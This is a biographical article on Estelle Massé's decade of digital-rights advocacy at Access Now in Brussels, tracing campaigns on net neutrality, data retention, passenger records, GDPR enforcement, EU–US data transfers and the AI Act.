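# Estelle Massé: a career in digital rights at Access Now in Brussels

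## Education, internships and first years at Access Now, to 2015

Estelle Massé is a specialist in European digital policy who worked at the campaign group Access Now in Brussels from late 2013 to mid-2023. Massé's earliest recorded title there was policy analyst. The last was Europe Legislative Manager and Global Data Protection Lead, as listed in *Estelle Massé*, a speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Massé then joined the European Commission, one of the institutions Massé had lobbied while at Access Now. A conference speaker page, *Estelle Massé*, gives the post there as policy officer for international affairs and data flows in the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers (DG Justice).

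### Access Now, EDRi and the making of an EU law

Access Now, known in its early years as Access, is an international non-profit that campaigns for human rights online. In *Access Now testifies on mass surveillance at European Parliament*, Massé (2015) described its round-the-clock helpline for activists and journalists who need to secure their communications, and its policy team, which supplies lawmakers with analysis. Its most frequent partner in Brussels was European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital-rights groups founded in 2002. According to its *Annual Report* for 2013, EDRi had 35 member organisations and a Brussels staff of four.

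The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. In Parliament, committees of elected members (MEPs) rework the draft before the full Parliament votes, and one MEP in each committee, the rapporteur, leads the work on the text. Parliament and the Council have to approve the same wording, which they usually agree on in closed negotiations with the Commission called trilogues. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive leaves each state to write its own law to carry it out.

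An advocacy group has no vote at any of these stages, but it can answer a Commission consultation, draft amendments for sympathetic MEPs, write to a committee in the week before a vote, or lobby the national ministries that shape the Council's position. In 2013, EDRi answered six consultations and sent national ministries a letter on data protection in eight languages. Trilogues are harder to influence because the drafts are secret, so leaks matter a great deal. After adoption, regulators still have to interpret the law, and courts can strike it down.

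Three terms from data protection law recur in Massé's career. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. A data protection authority is the national regulator that handles complaints and enforces the GDPR. An adequacy decision is a European Commission finding that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for data to be sent there without extra safeguards.

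### Training and arrival in Brussels

The fullest account of Massé's training is *Estelle Masse*, a biography from the 2017 edition of re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. Massé took three bachelor's degrees in applied languages, at universities in France, Ireland and Spain, and then a master's in European law at the University of Granada. The master's thesis examined the shared competences of the EU and its member states in protecting fundamental rights, roughly the question of who may legislate when a right such as privacy is at stake. Massé returned to that question at work in January 2015, in a post on a leaked European Parliament study which concluded that the EU now had only limited power to legislate on data retention.

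Massé did two internships before joining Access Now, one at EDRi and one at UNESCO in Barcelona. The biography dates neither, but it describes EDRi as an association of 32 groups, which matches the membership in EDRi's *Annual Report 2012* (2014). Without a dated article, 2012 or early 2013 is a reasonable guess for the EDRi internship, but only a guess, because people often copy such figures from older web pages.

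Massé's start at Access Now has no official date either. The oldest item listed under Massé's name in Access Now's *Estelle Massé (Archived Bio)* is a post of 13 November 2013, but this does not establish when Massé was hired. Access Now had been covering the same subject since September, and its posts of 26 September and 7 October are not on the list. Their absence is consistent with Massé arriving that autumn but does not prove it. The list also includes press releases and joint papers as well as blog posts, so an entry shows that Access Now credited Massé, not necessarily that Massé was the sole author.

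That first post was about mass surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers had begun to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, and in September the Parliament's committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) opened an inquiry. Access Now's *LIBE Series 7, 8 and 9* summarises three hearings held between 14 October and 11 November, the first on whether the alleged surveillance was legal under international and EU law. Massé followed the inquiry to its fifteenth hearing in December, by which time the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, had given evidence. This work was closer to reporting than to campaigning, which began with telecoms.

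### Net neutrality, 2013 to 2016

On 11 September 2013 the Commission proposed a Telecoms Single Market Regulation. It covered roaming charges, radio spectrum and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike, whatever its source or content. EDRi (2013) reported in its newsletter that day that Article 23 of the draft let providers sell "specialised services" with a defined quality or dedicated capacity. Campaigners feared a two-speed internet, in which Google or Facebook could pay for priority and a new company could not. Another provision let providers block traffic to "prevent or impede serious crime", without defining any of those terms or requiring a court order.

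In a leaked opinion, DG Justice, the Commission department that Massé would later join, objected that the draft would restrict people's freedom to communicate. The commissioners still voted 25 to 3 to keep the provisions. EDRi's director, Joe McNamee, predicted that they would be "about as useful as an umbrella in a hurricane".

In her first posts on the file, on 10 and 11 December 2013, Massé argued that net neutrality also protects privacy and that the draft had dangerous loopholes. She also warned that the Parliament was rushing, with elections due the following May. Access and EDRi put their main demand in a joint paper, which set out four criteria for a specialised service so that providers could not stretch the term. Access Now lists this paper and several others under 18 December 2015, apparently the day it uploaded a batch of older files to its website. One of them, a comparison of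 two rival drafts, refers to a committee vote on Monday 24 February as upcoming, so it must date from early 2014.

The committees on culture and on legal affairs voted on 21 January 2014, and the internal market committee two days later. In a headline, Massé called the first two votes "some sweet, some sour". The industry committee was the lead committee, and its rapporteur, the conservative Pilar del Castillo Vera, had written a draft that Access and EDRi thought would undermine net neutrality. They preferred an alternative from the socialist Catherine Trautmann, which the Greens also backed. Access Now ran a countdown under Massé's name ("One more week to save net neutrality in Europe!", then one day), but the committee postponed its vote until 18 March. On 3 April the full Parliament adopted a version with a narrower definition of specialised services, and Massé called it an important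 step in a post that day.

The Council then took eleven months to agree its own position. When the governments presented a joint text on 4 March 2015, Massé asked in a headline whether it was "a wolf in sheep's clothing". In a post on Access Now's site on 10 March, she complained that the digital commissioner, Günther Oettinger, had compared internet campaigners to the Taliban. Trilogue negotiators reached a deal late on 29 June. (A later Access Now post dates it to 3 July, but the organisation had already responded on 30 June.) Access Now said the text "both protects and undermines" net neutrality.

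The Parliament adopted the regulation on 27 October 2015. It requires providers to treat traffic equally and forbids them to block or slow particular content, with a short list of exceptions. It allows "reasonable" traffic management and separate services that need a guaranteed quality, and it does not ban zero-rating outright, so providers may be able to exempt a favoured app from a customer's data allowance. Massé called the law "ambiguous" in her headline for Access Now, which seems fair. The advocates had won a binding rule for the whole EU, but without the precise definitions that the Parliament had voted for in 2014.

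Much therefore depended on the guidelines that BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, had to write on how to apply the law. In May 2016 Access Now joined a coalition of 72 NGOs from more than 25 countries that asked the regulators to interpret the law strictly. The August 2016 guidelines kept the exceptions fairly narrow but left most zero-rating to be judged case by case. Massé's share in any of this is hard to isolate. Some 80 groups had signed a joint letter on net neutrality in 2013, before Massé's name appears in connection with the issue. The argument over who pays for networks came back in 2023, when telecoms companies demanded a "fair share" from large platforms.

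### Data retention and airline passenger records

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years, in case the police needed them. Digital Rights Ireland, an EDRi member, and a large group of Austrian plaintiffs challenged it in court. Before the hearing, the judges at the EU's Court of Justice asked for evidence, including any statistics that showed better detection of serious crime. EDRi (2013) printed the questions, and in its next newsletter EDRi (2013) reported the Austrian government's answer. Prosecutors had used retained data in 326 cases over a year. The data had helped in 56 of the 139 closed cases, mostly thefts, drug offences and stalking, and none involved terrorism.

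On 8 April 2014 the Court annulled the directive. The plaintiffs had won the case, and Massé explained it in posts on the Advocate General's opinion in December 2013 and on the judgment itself. The ruling did not automatically remove the national laws. In July 2014 the British parliament passed a new retention act within days, and Access notified the Commission that the act breached EU law. The Commission acknowledged the notification. The Court settled the question in December 2016, when it ruled in cases from Sweden and Britain that EU law does not allow general and indiscriminate retention.

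The directive became Massé's standard argument against the next proposal, on passenger name records (PNR), the details that travellers give an airline when they book. The proposed directive required airlines to pass these records to national authorities, which would store them and screen passengers for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Access and EDRi objected that this was blanket retention again, now of travellers' data instead of phone users'. The comparison had some success in November 2014, when the Parliament asked the Court to check a PNR agreement with Canada. Then, in January 2015, gunmen attacked the Paris office of the satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, and in February the Parliament promised to finish the EU's PNR directive within the year.

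In June 2015 Access and EDRi reminded members of LIBE what had happened to the retention law. The committee still approved the PNR proposal on 15 July, by 32 votes to 27, which Access Now described as a slim majority. The directive became law in April 2016.

The Court ruled on the directive on 21 June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian Ligue des droits humains. It upheld the directive but read it very narrowly. States may use the data only against terrorism and against serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They may keep every passenger's records for six months, but they need some objective indication of risk to keep them for the full five years. They may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat, and they may not screen passengers with self-learning systems. The campaigners had failed to stop the law and were wrong that the Court would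 have to annul it, but the six-month limit supported their objection to storing everyone's data for years.

### France, and the speech of December 2015

The attack on *Charlie Hebdo* also changed the politics of surveillance in France. In late January 2015 more than 20 organisations asked governments not to respond to it with new surveillance powers. The press release, published by Scoop as *Charlie Hebdo must not be used to expand surveillance*, quotes Massé, then a policy analyst at Access, warning against "short-sighted national security reforms".

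The French government went ahead with an intelligence bill that, among other things, let the security services run algorithms on operators' networks to look for suspicious behaviour. In April, Access and 18 other organisations joined a coalition against it led by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. The campaign called the bill a "French Patriot Act", a reference to the American law passed after the September 2001 attacks. The Senate passed the bill on 9 June. On 23 July, France's Constitutional Council upheld most of it but struck out the part on surveillance abroad. That was the opponents' only gain, and it was soon reversed. Around the start of October, the National Assembly approved a separate bill on international surveillance, despite a protest letter from more than 20 groups, and that bill was law by the end of November.

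At EU level, the mood was briefly the opposite. Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for Snowden charges to be lifted* (2015) reported that on 29 October the Parliament voted by 342 to 274 for a resolution stating that governments had done too little to protect citizens' privacy. The resolution was not binding. The Paris attacks followed two weeks later, on 13 November.

Massé, still a policy analyst, spoke at the Parliament on 2 December 2015 at an event held by the left-wing GUE/NGL group. It was not a committee hearing, although Access Now used the word "testifying" in its headline. Much of the speech was about France. Massé counted four surveillance laws there "since December 2014", but the first two date from December 2013 and November 2014. The newest measure was the state-of-emergency law of 20 November, which allowed the police, without a warrant, to search homes by day or night and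 to copy data from electronic devices.

In the speech, Massé used the Paris attacks to argue against PNR. The authorities had already known about the attackers' flights, and the attackers had mostly travelled by car, so Massé saw no evidence that passenger records would have helped. That is a good point about one attack, though supporters of PNR could reply that the system was meant for other cases too. Massé instead proposed better cooperation between police and intelligence agencies, because in most earlier attacks in the EU, at least one national agency had known the attackers and had not shared what it knew.

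Massé also complained that citizens had waited eight years for the Court to annul the Data Retention Directive and fifteen for it to end Safe Harbour, the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and that nobody could compensate them for those years. She concluded that legislators should protect rights while they write a law, not leave judges to correct it later. Two weeks after the speech, LIBE, the committee whose hearings Massé had summarised in 2013, approved the text of the GDPR.

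## Leading data protection work, 2016 to 2020

After the GDPR vote, data protection became Massé's main subject, and the job title later reflected this. Massé was a policy analyst in December 2015 and a senior policy analyst by the re:publica conference in May 2017. Access Now's *Creating a Data Protection Framework* (2018), a guide for lawmakers published that January, gives the same title. The earliest dated source for the title Senior Policy Analyst and Global Data Protection Lead is a May press release from Access Now (2020). The biography *Estelle Massé* at Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado, also gives this title but is undated. The title could have changed at any point in the 28 months between the guide and the press release.

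### What Access Now wanted from the GDPR

When EU governments agreed on their version of the General Data Protection Regulation in June 2015, Access Now (2015) complained that it would let companies reuse people's data without their knowledge and send it to countries with no rules to protect it. Its spokesperson at the time was Raegan MacDonald, the European policy manager. That autumn, Access Now, EDRi, the Polish group Panoptykon and Privacy International sent the negotiators a list of "red lines" (EDRi, *General Data Protection Regulation*).

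Much of the list was about consent. The Council wanted consent to be "unambiguous", but the groups wanted it to be explicit, because a company could otherwise claim that anyone who kept browsing its website had agreed. They also wanted to stop companies from demanding unnecessary data as a condition of using a service, and gave the example of a flashlight app that asks for the user's contact list. They wanted much tighter limits on "legitimate interest", a ground on which a company can process data without asking for consent, and on the exceptions that let governments restrict people's rights for almost any "general public interest".

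The groups got part of what they wanted. The final text kept the word "unambiguous" but requires "a clear affirmative act", which rules out pre-ticked boxes. It also kept legitimate interest and broad exceptions for national and public security. In Access Now's *European Parliament approves new rules for data protection in the EU* (2015), Massé called the regulation "a very welcome and essential step" but said the compromise "lacks ambition in crucial parts of the text". The regulation also left some measures up to each country, which Access Now blamed on industry lobbying.

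### How enforcement works, and where it stalls

Suppose someone in Vienna thinks that Facebook has misused their data and complains to the Austrian data protection authority. The Austrian authority cannot decide the case alone because Facebook has its EU base in Dublin. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore leads the investigation and writes a draft decision, and the other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects their objections, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, and the Board settles the dispute by a vote that binds the Irish authority. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is higher.

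This spares companies from dealing with a different regulator in every country, but one slow authority can hold up a case for everybody. In January 2020, Access Now (2020) told the Commission that this was happening. Facebook, Google, Apple and Microsoft had all chosen Ireland as their base, and 20 months after the GDPR took effect, campaigners were still waiting for the Irish authority's first decision on a complaint or investigation. Access Now doubted that the authority could stand up to the companies and to its own government. The evidence for this serious charge was mostly indirect: decades of Irish efforts to attract American investment, and press reports of lobbying.

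Some cases stalled before they reached the lead authority. The GDPR allows countries to let NGOs bring complaints without a user's mandate, but many had not taken up the option. Most authorities were also short of staff and money, and some saw themselves partly as advisers to business. Spain's authority had written its cookie guidelines with IAB Spain, a digital advertising body, and they contradicted the advice of most other authorities.

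In June 2020 the European Commission acknowledged that no case had yet triggered the European Data Protection Board's dispute or urgency procedure. The Board decided its first dispute that November, over an Irish draft decision on Twitter, and in December the Irish authority fined the company €450,000.

### The progress reports of 2019 and 2020

Access Now's *On its first birthday, the GDPR needs to grow some teeth* (2019) counted 91 fines, compared with 59,000 reported data breaches and more than 95,000 complaints. By far the largest was a €50 million fine on Google from the French authority, the CNIL. It followed complaints by La Quadrature du Net and by noyb, a group chaired by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The CNIL could act outside the GDPR's lead-authority system, without waiting for Ireland, because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions.

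The first full progress report followed on 10 June 2019, and Access Now lists it under Massé's name. It covered the national laws of all 28 member states. Access Now's accompanying post, *A GDPR progress report* (2019), put total fines at nearly €60 million, so the Google fine made up most of the total. The main finding was that countries had used the GDPR's optional exceptions so differently that people's protection might depend on where they lived, and that a few had passed rules that contradicted the regulation. Spain, for example, had let political parties collect personal data from websites for election campaigns, until its Constitutional Court struck the provision down in May 2019.

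Access Now asked governments to bring their laws into line and the Commission to step in where they did not. It wanted the authorities to prioritise users' complaints and the Board to be more open about its discussions. It also acknowledged that "we cannot expect radical change in just 12 months."

By May 2020 Access Now had lost patience with enforcement of the GDPR. "If it is not enforced, it risks being as useful as a chocolate teapot," Massé said in the press release for the two-year report. Access Now published the report in its own name, and Massé spoke for it in the press. The report's main figures were 231 fines and sanctions up to March 2020, against 144,376 complaints in the first year alone. These figures cover different periods, and many complaints can properly end without a fine, so the ratio is limited evidence of weak enforcement. The Irish Times reported in *GDPR is two years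 old but still lacking resources* (2020) that Ireland and Luxembourg, the lead authorities for Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others, had not fined any of these companies. That is stronger evidence than the ratio.

The report also noted that only nine of 30 authorities, from the 27 EU countries plus Britain, Norway and Iceland, said they were happy with their resources. Access Now worried that an authority with little money would settle with a rich company on soft terms. It asked governments for more funding and more technical staff. It also asked the Commission to take legal action, known as infringement procedures, against member states that left their authorities without enough resources or undermined their independence.

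Access Now wanted the same response where authorities or courts used the GDPR against the press. In November 2018, Romania's data protection authority ordered an investigative news outlet to reveal its sources, under threat of a fine of up to €20 million, and Access Now reported similar abuses in Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. Massé told Nathan Eddy, for *How EU Authorities See GDPR Effectiveness Two Years In* (2020), that the law "clearly does not authorize" such abuses. She also proposed that the EU fund the authorities, so that companies could not "go shopping for a country that will be less strict". EDRi cited the report in an open letter that also called for infringement procedures.

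### The Commission's review and its expert group

The Commission's own review, published on 24 June 2020, was more positive. It found that the GDPR had "met most of its objectives", according to *European Commission says GDPR has met ‘most of its objectives’* (Banks, 2020). Between 2016 and 2019 the authorities' staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49%, and 69% of people over 16 in the EU had heard of the law. These figures are compatible with Access Now's, because the number of complaints had also risen and an authority's larger budget could still be too small.

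The Commission also conceded that enforcement had to improve, warned against using the GDPR to curtail press freedom, and said it was ready to use infringement procedures. Access Now (2020) welcomed these positions as close to its own recommendations. "The EU must put its money where its mouth is," Massé said. Access Now also suggested that many businesses had hoped the review would lead to changes in the law, although BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, agreed with the Commission that it was too early to revise it.

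The agreement between Access Now and the Commission is not entirely independent evidence, because Access Now had contributed to the Commission's review. It belonged to the Multistakeholder Expert Group, which the Commission consults on how the GDPR works in practice. According to a law-firm blog post, Inside Privacy's *European Commissions issues report on the implementation of the GDPR* (2019), the group includes civil society, business, academics and practitioners, and its work did much to inform the Commission's interim report of July 2019. Members answer questionnaires and comment at meetings, but they have no vote on the Commission's conclusions.

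Access Now spoke at the group's meetings of 18 September 2018 and 5 March 2019, and sent written comments in November 2018, April 2019 and January 2020 (Access Now, 2019). The group delivered its joint contribution to the review on 17 June 2020, a week before publication. Biographies call Massé a member, but Access Now described the seat as the organisation's, so Massé presumably sat as its representative. In September 2023, after Massé had left, the European Commission was sending the group questions for the next review, due in 2024 (European Commission, 2023).

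Lack of money, the explanation Access Now stressed most in these years for weak GDPR enforcement, has held up only partly. In *5 years* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties still called Ireland the bottleneck, although the Irish authority's budget was by then among the EU's five largest. When Ireland produced draft decisions in major cases, the other authorities routinely outvoted it to force tougher action. In January 2020, Access Now saw no need to reform the GDPR's rules and wanted authorities to use their existing powers, but by July 2022 it was asking for a new law to support enforcement.

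### Advice to lawmakers outside the EU

The January 2018 guide was for governments writing their own privacy laws, among them India, Brazil, Argentina, Tunisia, Japan and South Korea. It names Massé as the contact, not as the author. Access Now set out ten things to do and five to avoid, with notes on its experience of the GDPR negotiations. The guide centres on eight principles, drawn largely from older Council of Europe and OECD agreements. Two of them are that a company may collect data only for a specific purpose and that it may collect no more than that purpose requires.

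Some of the advice was about procedure. MEPs had copied lobbyists' GDPR amendments word for word, and campaigners had exposed this by comparing the texts in public. Through a freedom of information request, Access Now had obtained an email showing that the Commission's home affairs department worked alongside the US administration early in the reform. Access Now therefore told lawmakers to disclose drafts and meetings from the start, and described the EU's own trilogues as "notoriously opaque".

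On content, Access Now advised other countries not to copy the GDPR everywhere. It warned them off legitimate interest without strict limits, and off broad exemptions for national security. It supported a right to have a service delete your data when you leave, but opposed a "right to be forgotten". (It later criticised a Spanish law with a right of that name, which made social networks remove content.)

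Brazil passed a law close to the GDPR in 2018, though at first without the independent regulator that Access Now considered essential. Countries like Brazil used the GDPR itself as their baseline, so the guide's own influence is hard to measure. Access Now adapted the advice for Congress in *Data protection in the United States* and held a data privacy summit in Washington in March 2019, but the United States still had no general federal privacy law.

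### Data transfers to the United States

The Safe Harbour arrangement of 2000 relied on American companies to certify themselves. Schrems challenged it over Facebook's data transfers from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. Massé explained the case in a post on 5 October 2015, and the next day the EU's Court of Justice invalidated the arrangement. EDRi and Access Now welcomed the ruling in a joint submission, calling Safe Harbour "beyond repair". In their red lines for the GDPR, they also wanted the Parliament to have a veto over such arrangements and each one to expire after five years. The final GDPR includes neither measure, but it does require a review at least every four years.

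The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. It added written assurances from the US government, an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance, and an annual review. Access Now's archive lists a coalition letter on Privacy Shield under Massé's name, dated 11 October 2016, but nine other documents under her name have the same date, so it is probably an upload date. Access Now used the annual reviews to press its case. On 3 September 2018 it called on the Commission to suspend Privacy Shield because the US government had not taken the steps needed to protect Europeans' privacy, and it commented again in 2019.

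The Commission kept the arrangement, and in July 2020 the Court struck it down in a second case involving Schrems. The judges found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence services. Access Now had been right about the weakness, although the ruling resulted from Schrems's litigation rather than the reviews.

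On 7 October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order requiring US intelligence agencies to keep surveillance necessary and proportionate, and setting up a new court to review complaints. Access Now said this was not enough. The Commission disagreed and in July 2023 adopted an adequacy decision for the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, the third such arrangement. Campaigners' objections to the first two had prevailed in court. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new decision, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice.

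### The ePrivacy Regulation

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of calls and messages, and is the reason websites ask for consent to cookies. In July 2016 Massé argued in a post for Access Now that the Commission should update this "cookie law" rather than repeal it. In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation that would also cover newer services such as WhatsApp. The Parliament settled its position that October, but the national governments had not yet agreed on theirs.

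In December 2018 Access Now and 37 consumer organisations, NGOs and internet companies urged the Council to advance the ePrivacy reform. Massé's headline on the subject in May 2019 was "no political will to protect users' rights". The delay mattered in practice because consent to cookies now had to meet the GDPR's standard. According to the Commission, only 3 of the 27 countries had properly adapted their ePrivacy laws to that standard as of January 2020.

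In February 2021 the governments finally agreed on a text, which Access Now called "underwhelming". Negotiators in a trilogue work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. In July 2021 Access Now, noyb, EDRi, the Danish group IT-Pol and Privacy International published their own four-column document with their proposal for the final law. This was a practical way to lobby because negotiators could copy clauses straight from it, but Parliament and Council never reached a deal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, which left the 2002 directive in force.

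## Europe Legislative Manager, 2021 to 2023

The earliest dated use of the title Europe Legislative Manager is in the signatures to Access Now's *Open letter to the EU* (2022), dated 1 March. In it, Massé and two colleagues asked the EU's foreign policy chief and four commissioners for help during the war in Ukraine. They wanted operators to waive charges for calls to Ukraine, governments to lift SIM-card registration for refugees, and border agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. A press release from May 2021 still gave Massé's title as senior policy analyst, so the change probably came between those dates. Access Now was slow to update titles, though, and its GDPR reports of 2022 and 2023 still print the old one beside Massé's email address.

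According to Access Now's archived biography, the post covered data protection, privacy, surveillance and telecoms policy, and Massé led its data protection work in the EU and worldwide. The IAPP's profile, *Estelle Massé*, gives the same description with her older title, so the promotion seems to have changed her field of work very little.

The archived biography is also the only source for two advisory seats, on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Data Policy and on the Reference Panel of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities. The biography gives no dates for either seat and does not describe what Massé did in them.

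### From better enforcement to a new law

In May 2021 Access Now still thought the EU could fix GDPR enforcement without new legislation, and said it was too soon to revise the law. *GDPR*, the press release for its three-year report, listed 593 fines and sanctions up to March 2021 and quoted Massé calling the law's implementation "nothing but hot air". Data protection authorities complained of poor communication tools, incompatible national procedures and trouble working out who was in charge of a case. Access Now proposed a shared tool, clearer guidelines, more money and more use of the urgency procedure, which lets an authority act without waiting for the lead regulator.

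A year later Massé wanted a new law. In *Four Years Under the EU GDPR*, Massé (2022) counted 1,132 fines worth €1.64 billion and gave the authorities credit for them, but cross-border cases were the problem. The European Data Protection Board had recorded 209 draft decisions and 141 final ones in 2021, yet none of the roughly 50 cross-border complaints noyb had filed since 2018 had been resolved. Noyb tends to pick large companies and contested points of law, so its cases are hardly typical. Massé partly blamed the Irish authority for consulting the others late or deciding the scope of a case alone. But each authority also followed its own country's procedural law, and some of those laws prevented a lead authority from showing its draft decision to the others.

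Access Now had also commissioned the Data Protection Law Scholars Network, a group of academics, to study how data protection authorities handle complaints. The study came out in June 2022. As Massé summarised it, the authorities disagreed on which complaints to admit, how and where people could file them, what to tell complainants and when to fast-track a case, so people in different countries did not have an equal right to complain. This supported the case for legislation, because more staff in Dublin would not have made the rules in other countries more alike.

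People could also bypass the authorities by suing. Access Now (2022) listed Massé on a panel about GDPR lawsuits at a Brussels data protection conference that May, with a speaker from noyb. In the July report, Massé was wary of relying on lawsuits because national courts do not have to coordinate with each other and may know little about data protection. Massé also recalled that the Commission had designed the GDPR's complaints system partly because people rarely went to court over their data, often for fear of the costs.

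Massé therefore asked the Commission for a separate law that would support the GDPR without amending it. The law could give the Board more power over large cross-border cases, make its guidelines binding and give complainants throughout the EU a right to be heard. Access Now conceded in *Four years of slow enforcement* that even a separate law carried "political risks of re-opening past lobbying wounds and battles".

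The report also proposed a quicker remedy. A company can use the lead-authority system only if it has a "main establishment" in the EU, and Massé doubted that some American companies really made their decisions in Dublin. If a company did not, any national authority could pursue it, as the French authority had pursued Google in 2019. Access Now had already written to the Board about this in April 2021, in a letter it lists under Massé's name.

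In October 2022 the Commission announced that it would propose a law on enforcement procedures. (Massé later dated the plan to "early 2022", which must be a slip, because Access Now was still asking for it that July.) Access Now's influence is hard to separate from that of the regulators, because the Board wrote to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, eight days before the announcement, according to the reference list in the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*.

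*Five Years Under the EU GDPR* (Massé, 2023) reported 1,641 fines worth €2.79 billion as of 12 May 2023. Luxembourg's authority imposed more than a quarter of that sum in a single €746 million fine on Amazon in 2021. Massé argued that the largest companies could pay such fines without changing their business models. Massé wrote that some treated the GDPR as an à la carte menu, skipping the duties that seemed least likely to bring a fine. Most of the report was a detailed plan for the coming law.

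### The Commission's draft and the law of 2025

On 20 June, before the draft appeared, IAPP's *Advocacy groups voice redress concerns in proposed GDPR enforcement harmonization* (2023) reported that 24 NGOs had written to the Commission, with a legal opinion that complainants might lose rights in cross-border cases. This is probably the joint letter that Access Now listed under Massé's name two days later.

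The Commission presented the draft on 4 July 2023. It was mainly meant to bring out disagreements between authorities earlier. The European Commission's *Data protection* (2023) explained that a lead authority would have to send its counterparts a "summary of key issues", with its first views on the case, so that they could respond during the investigation. Individuals would know what a complaint had to contain, and companies would have clearer rights of defence, according to *The Commission proposes new rules to ensure stronger enforcement of the GDPR*, a notice from a European documentation centre in Spain. In the law journal eucrim, Pingen quoted a statement in which Reynders said the Commission had listened to regulators, civil society and industry.

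Massé responded the same day in Access Now's *European Commission plan to improve GDPR enforcement will limit people’s access*. Access Now accepted that the draft clarified how authorities should work together, but objected that it limited complainants' part in their own cases. Massé wanted clear deadlines for ending violations and a guarantee that authorities would hear people's concerns whatever the outcome. The consumer organisation BEUC was just as critical, predicting in *New Commission proposal falls short in boosting GDPR enforcement* (2023) that the draft would be of little help to consumers without substantial changes.

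The dispute was largely about whether a complainant and a company should have equal standing. Access Now thought they should, because the data is the complainant's and the company already has more money and better lawyers. The opposing view is that the company needs stronger rights of defence, including full access to the evidence, because only it faces a fine. In April 2024 the Parliament sided mostly with the campaigners and voted for equal treatment and a joint case file that both sides could read. The Parliament gave up most of this in its June 2025 deal with the Council.

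The table compares Massé's May 2023 requests with the final text, the European Parliament and Council's 2025 regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*.

| Request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Same rules for national and cross-border complaints | Cross-border cases only |
| A single check on whether a complaint is admissible | Yes; the first authority's finding binds the lead authority |
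| Equal rights for complainant and company to be heard and see documents | Complainants can comment in writing on preliminary findings and before a rejection, with narrower access to the file |
| A reasoned decision in every case | A decision in every case, which the complainant can challenge in court |
| A draft decision within 8 months of the complaint | 15 months from when the lead authority accepts the case, plus up to 12 more in complex cases |
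| Possibly a fast track for some cases | A simple procedure (12 months) and an early resolution procedure |
| Possibly a point person for cooperation at each authority | No such requirement |
| A new IT system for the authorities | A shared electronic file, which complainants and companies cannot open directly |

Access Now got the separate law it had asked for, and legislators did not change the GDPR itself. It got much less of what it wanted on speed. Even the 15-month limit is fairly weak, because a decision remains valid if the authority misses it. However, judges must take a missed deadline into account when someone sues an authority for not handling a complaint. The law also partly curbs the solo decisions that Massé had criticised in Ireland. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the Board for a binding decision.

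Access Now came to dislike at least one version of the fast track it had suggested. Before the last round of negotiations in May 2025, nearly two years after Massé's last listed work there, it asked the negotiators to reconsider early resolution. This procedure lets an authority close a case once the company has stopped the infringement. EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) warned that authorities might settle disputes this way without hearing the people affected. The warning seems overstated, since the law gives a complainant four weeks to object, although someone who misses the message loses the chance.

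EDRi welcomed the deadline and the duty to decide every case, but thought the law could make it harder to complain. (It gave the ordinary deadline as 12 months, which is the limit for simple cases.) It also feared that if enforcement stayed slow, opponents of the GDPR would use this as a reason to reopen the regulation, a risk Access Now had accepted in 2022.

*New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) gives the start date as 2 April 2027. The deadlines apply only to complaints filed after that, so the first ordinary draft decisions under them will not be due until about summer 2028.

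### The AI Act

Massé's part in the AI Act was small by comparison. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Two months before the proposal, Massé and two Access Now colleagues, Fanny Hidvégi and Daniel Leufer, had argued against this approach in a post titled "The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks". They objected that companies would end up managing the risks of systems they wanted to sell, when people ought to have firm rights against those systems. Massé cited the post in the five-year GDPR report to support the complaint that companies were weighing the risk of a fine against the cost of obeying the law.

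When the proposal came out on 21 April, Access Now said it did not meet the minimum needed to safeguard human rights. Access Now lists both this response and a submission to the Commission's consultation on 5 August under Massé's name, but neither listing shows who drafted the text. Colleagues such as Leufer, Hidvégi and Caterina Rodelli usually spoke publicly for Access Now on the Act.

In November 2021 Access Now joined more than 110 groups in a statement calling for wider bans, checks on the effects of AI systems on fundamental rights, and ways for people to seek redress. In December 2022 Access Now and its partners asked for the Act to protect people regardless of their migration status.

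Massé spoke on a panel called "The AI Act: The State of The Art" at the IAPP's European congress in 2022. The congress took place in Brussels in November, according to a notice from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD, 2022). The IAPP's page gives only the panel's title. In July 2023, Massé mentioned the Act in passing as one of the newer EU laws that depended on the GDPR working. Massé has made no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI, and a concern with fundamental rights does not imply a view on it either way.

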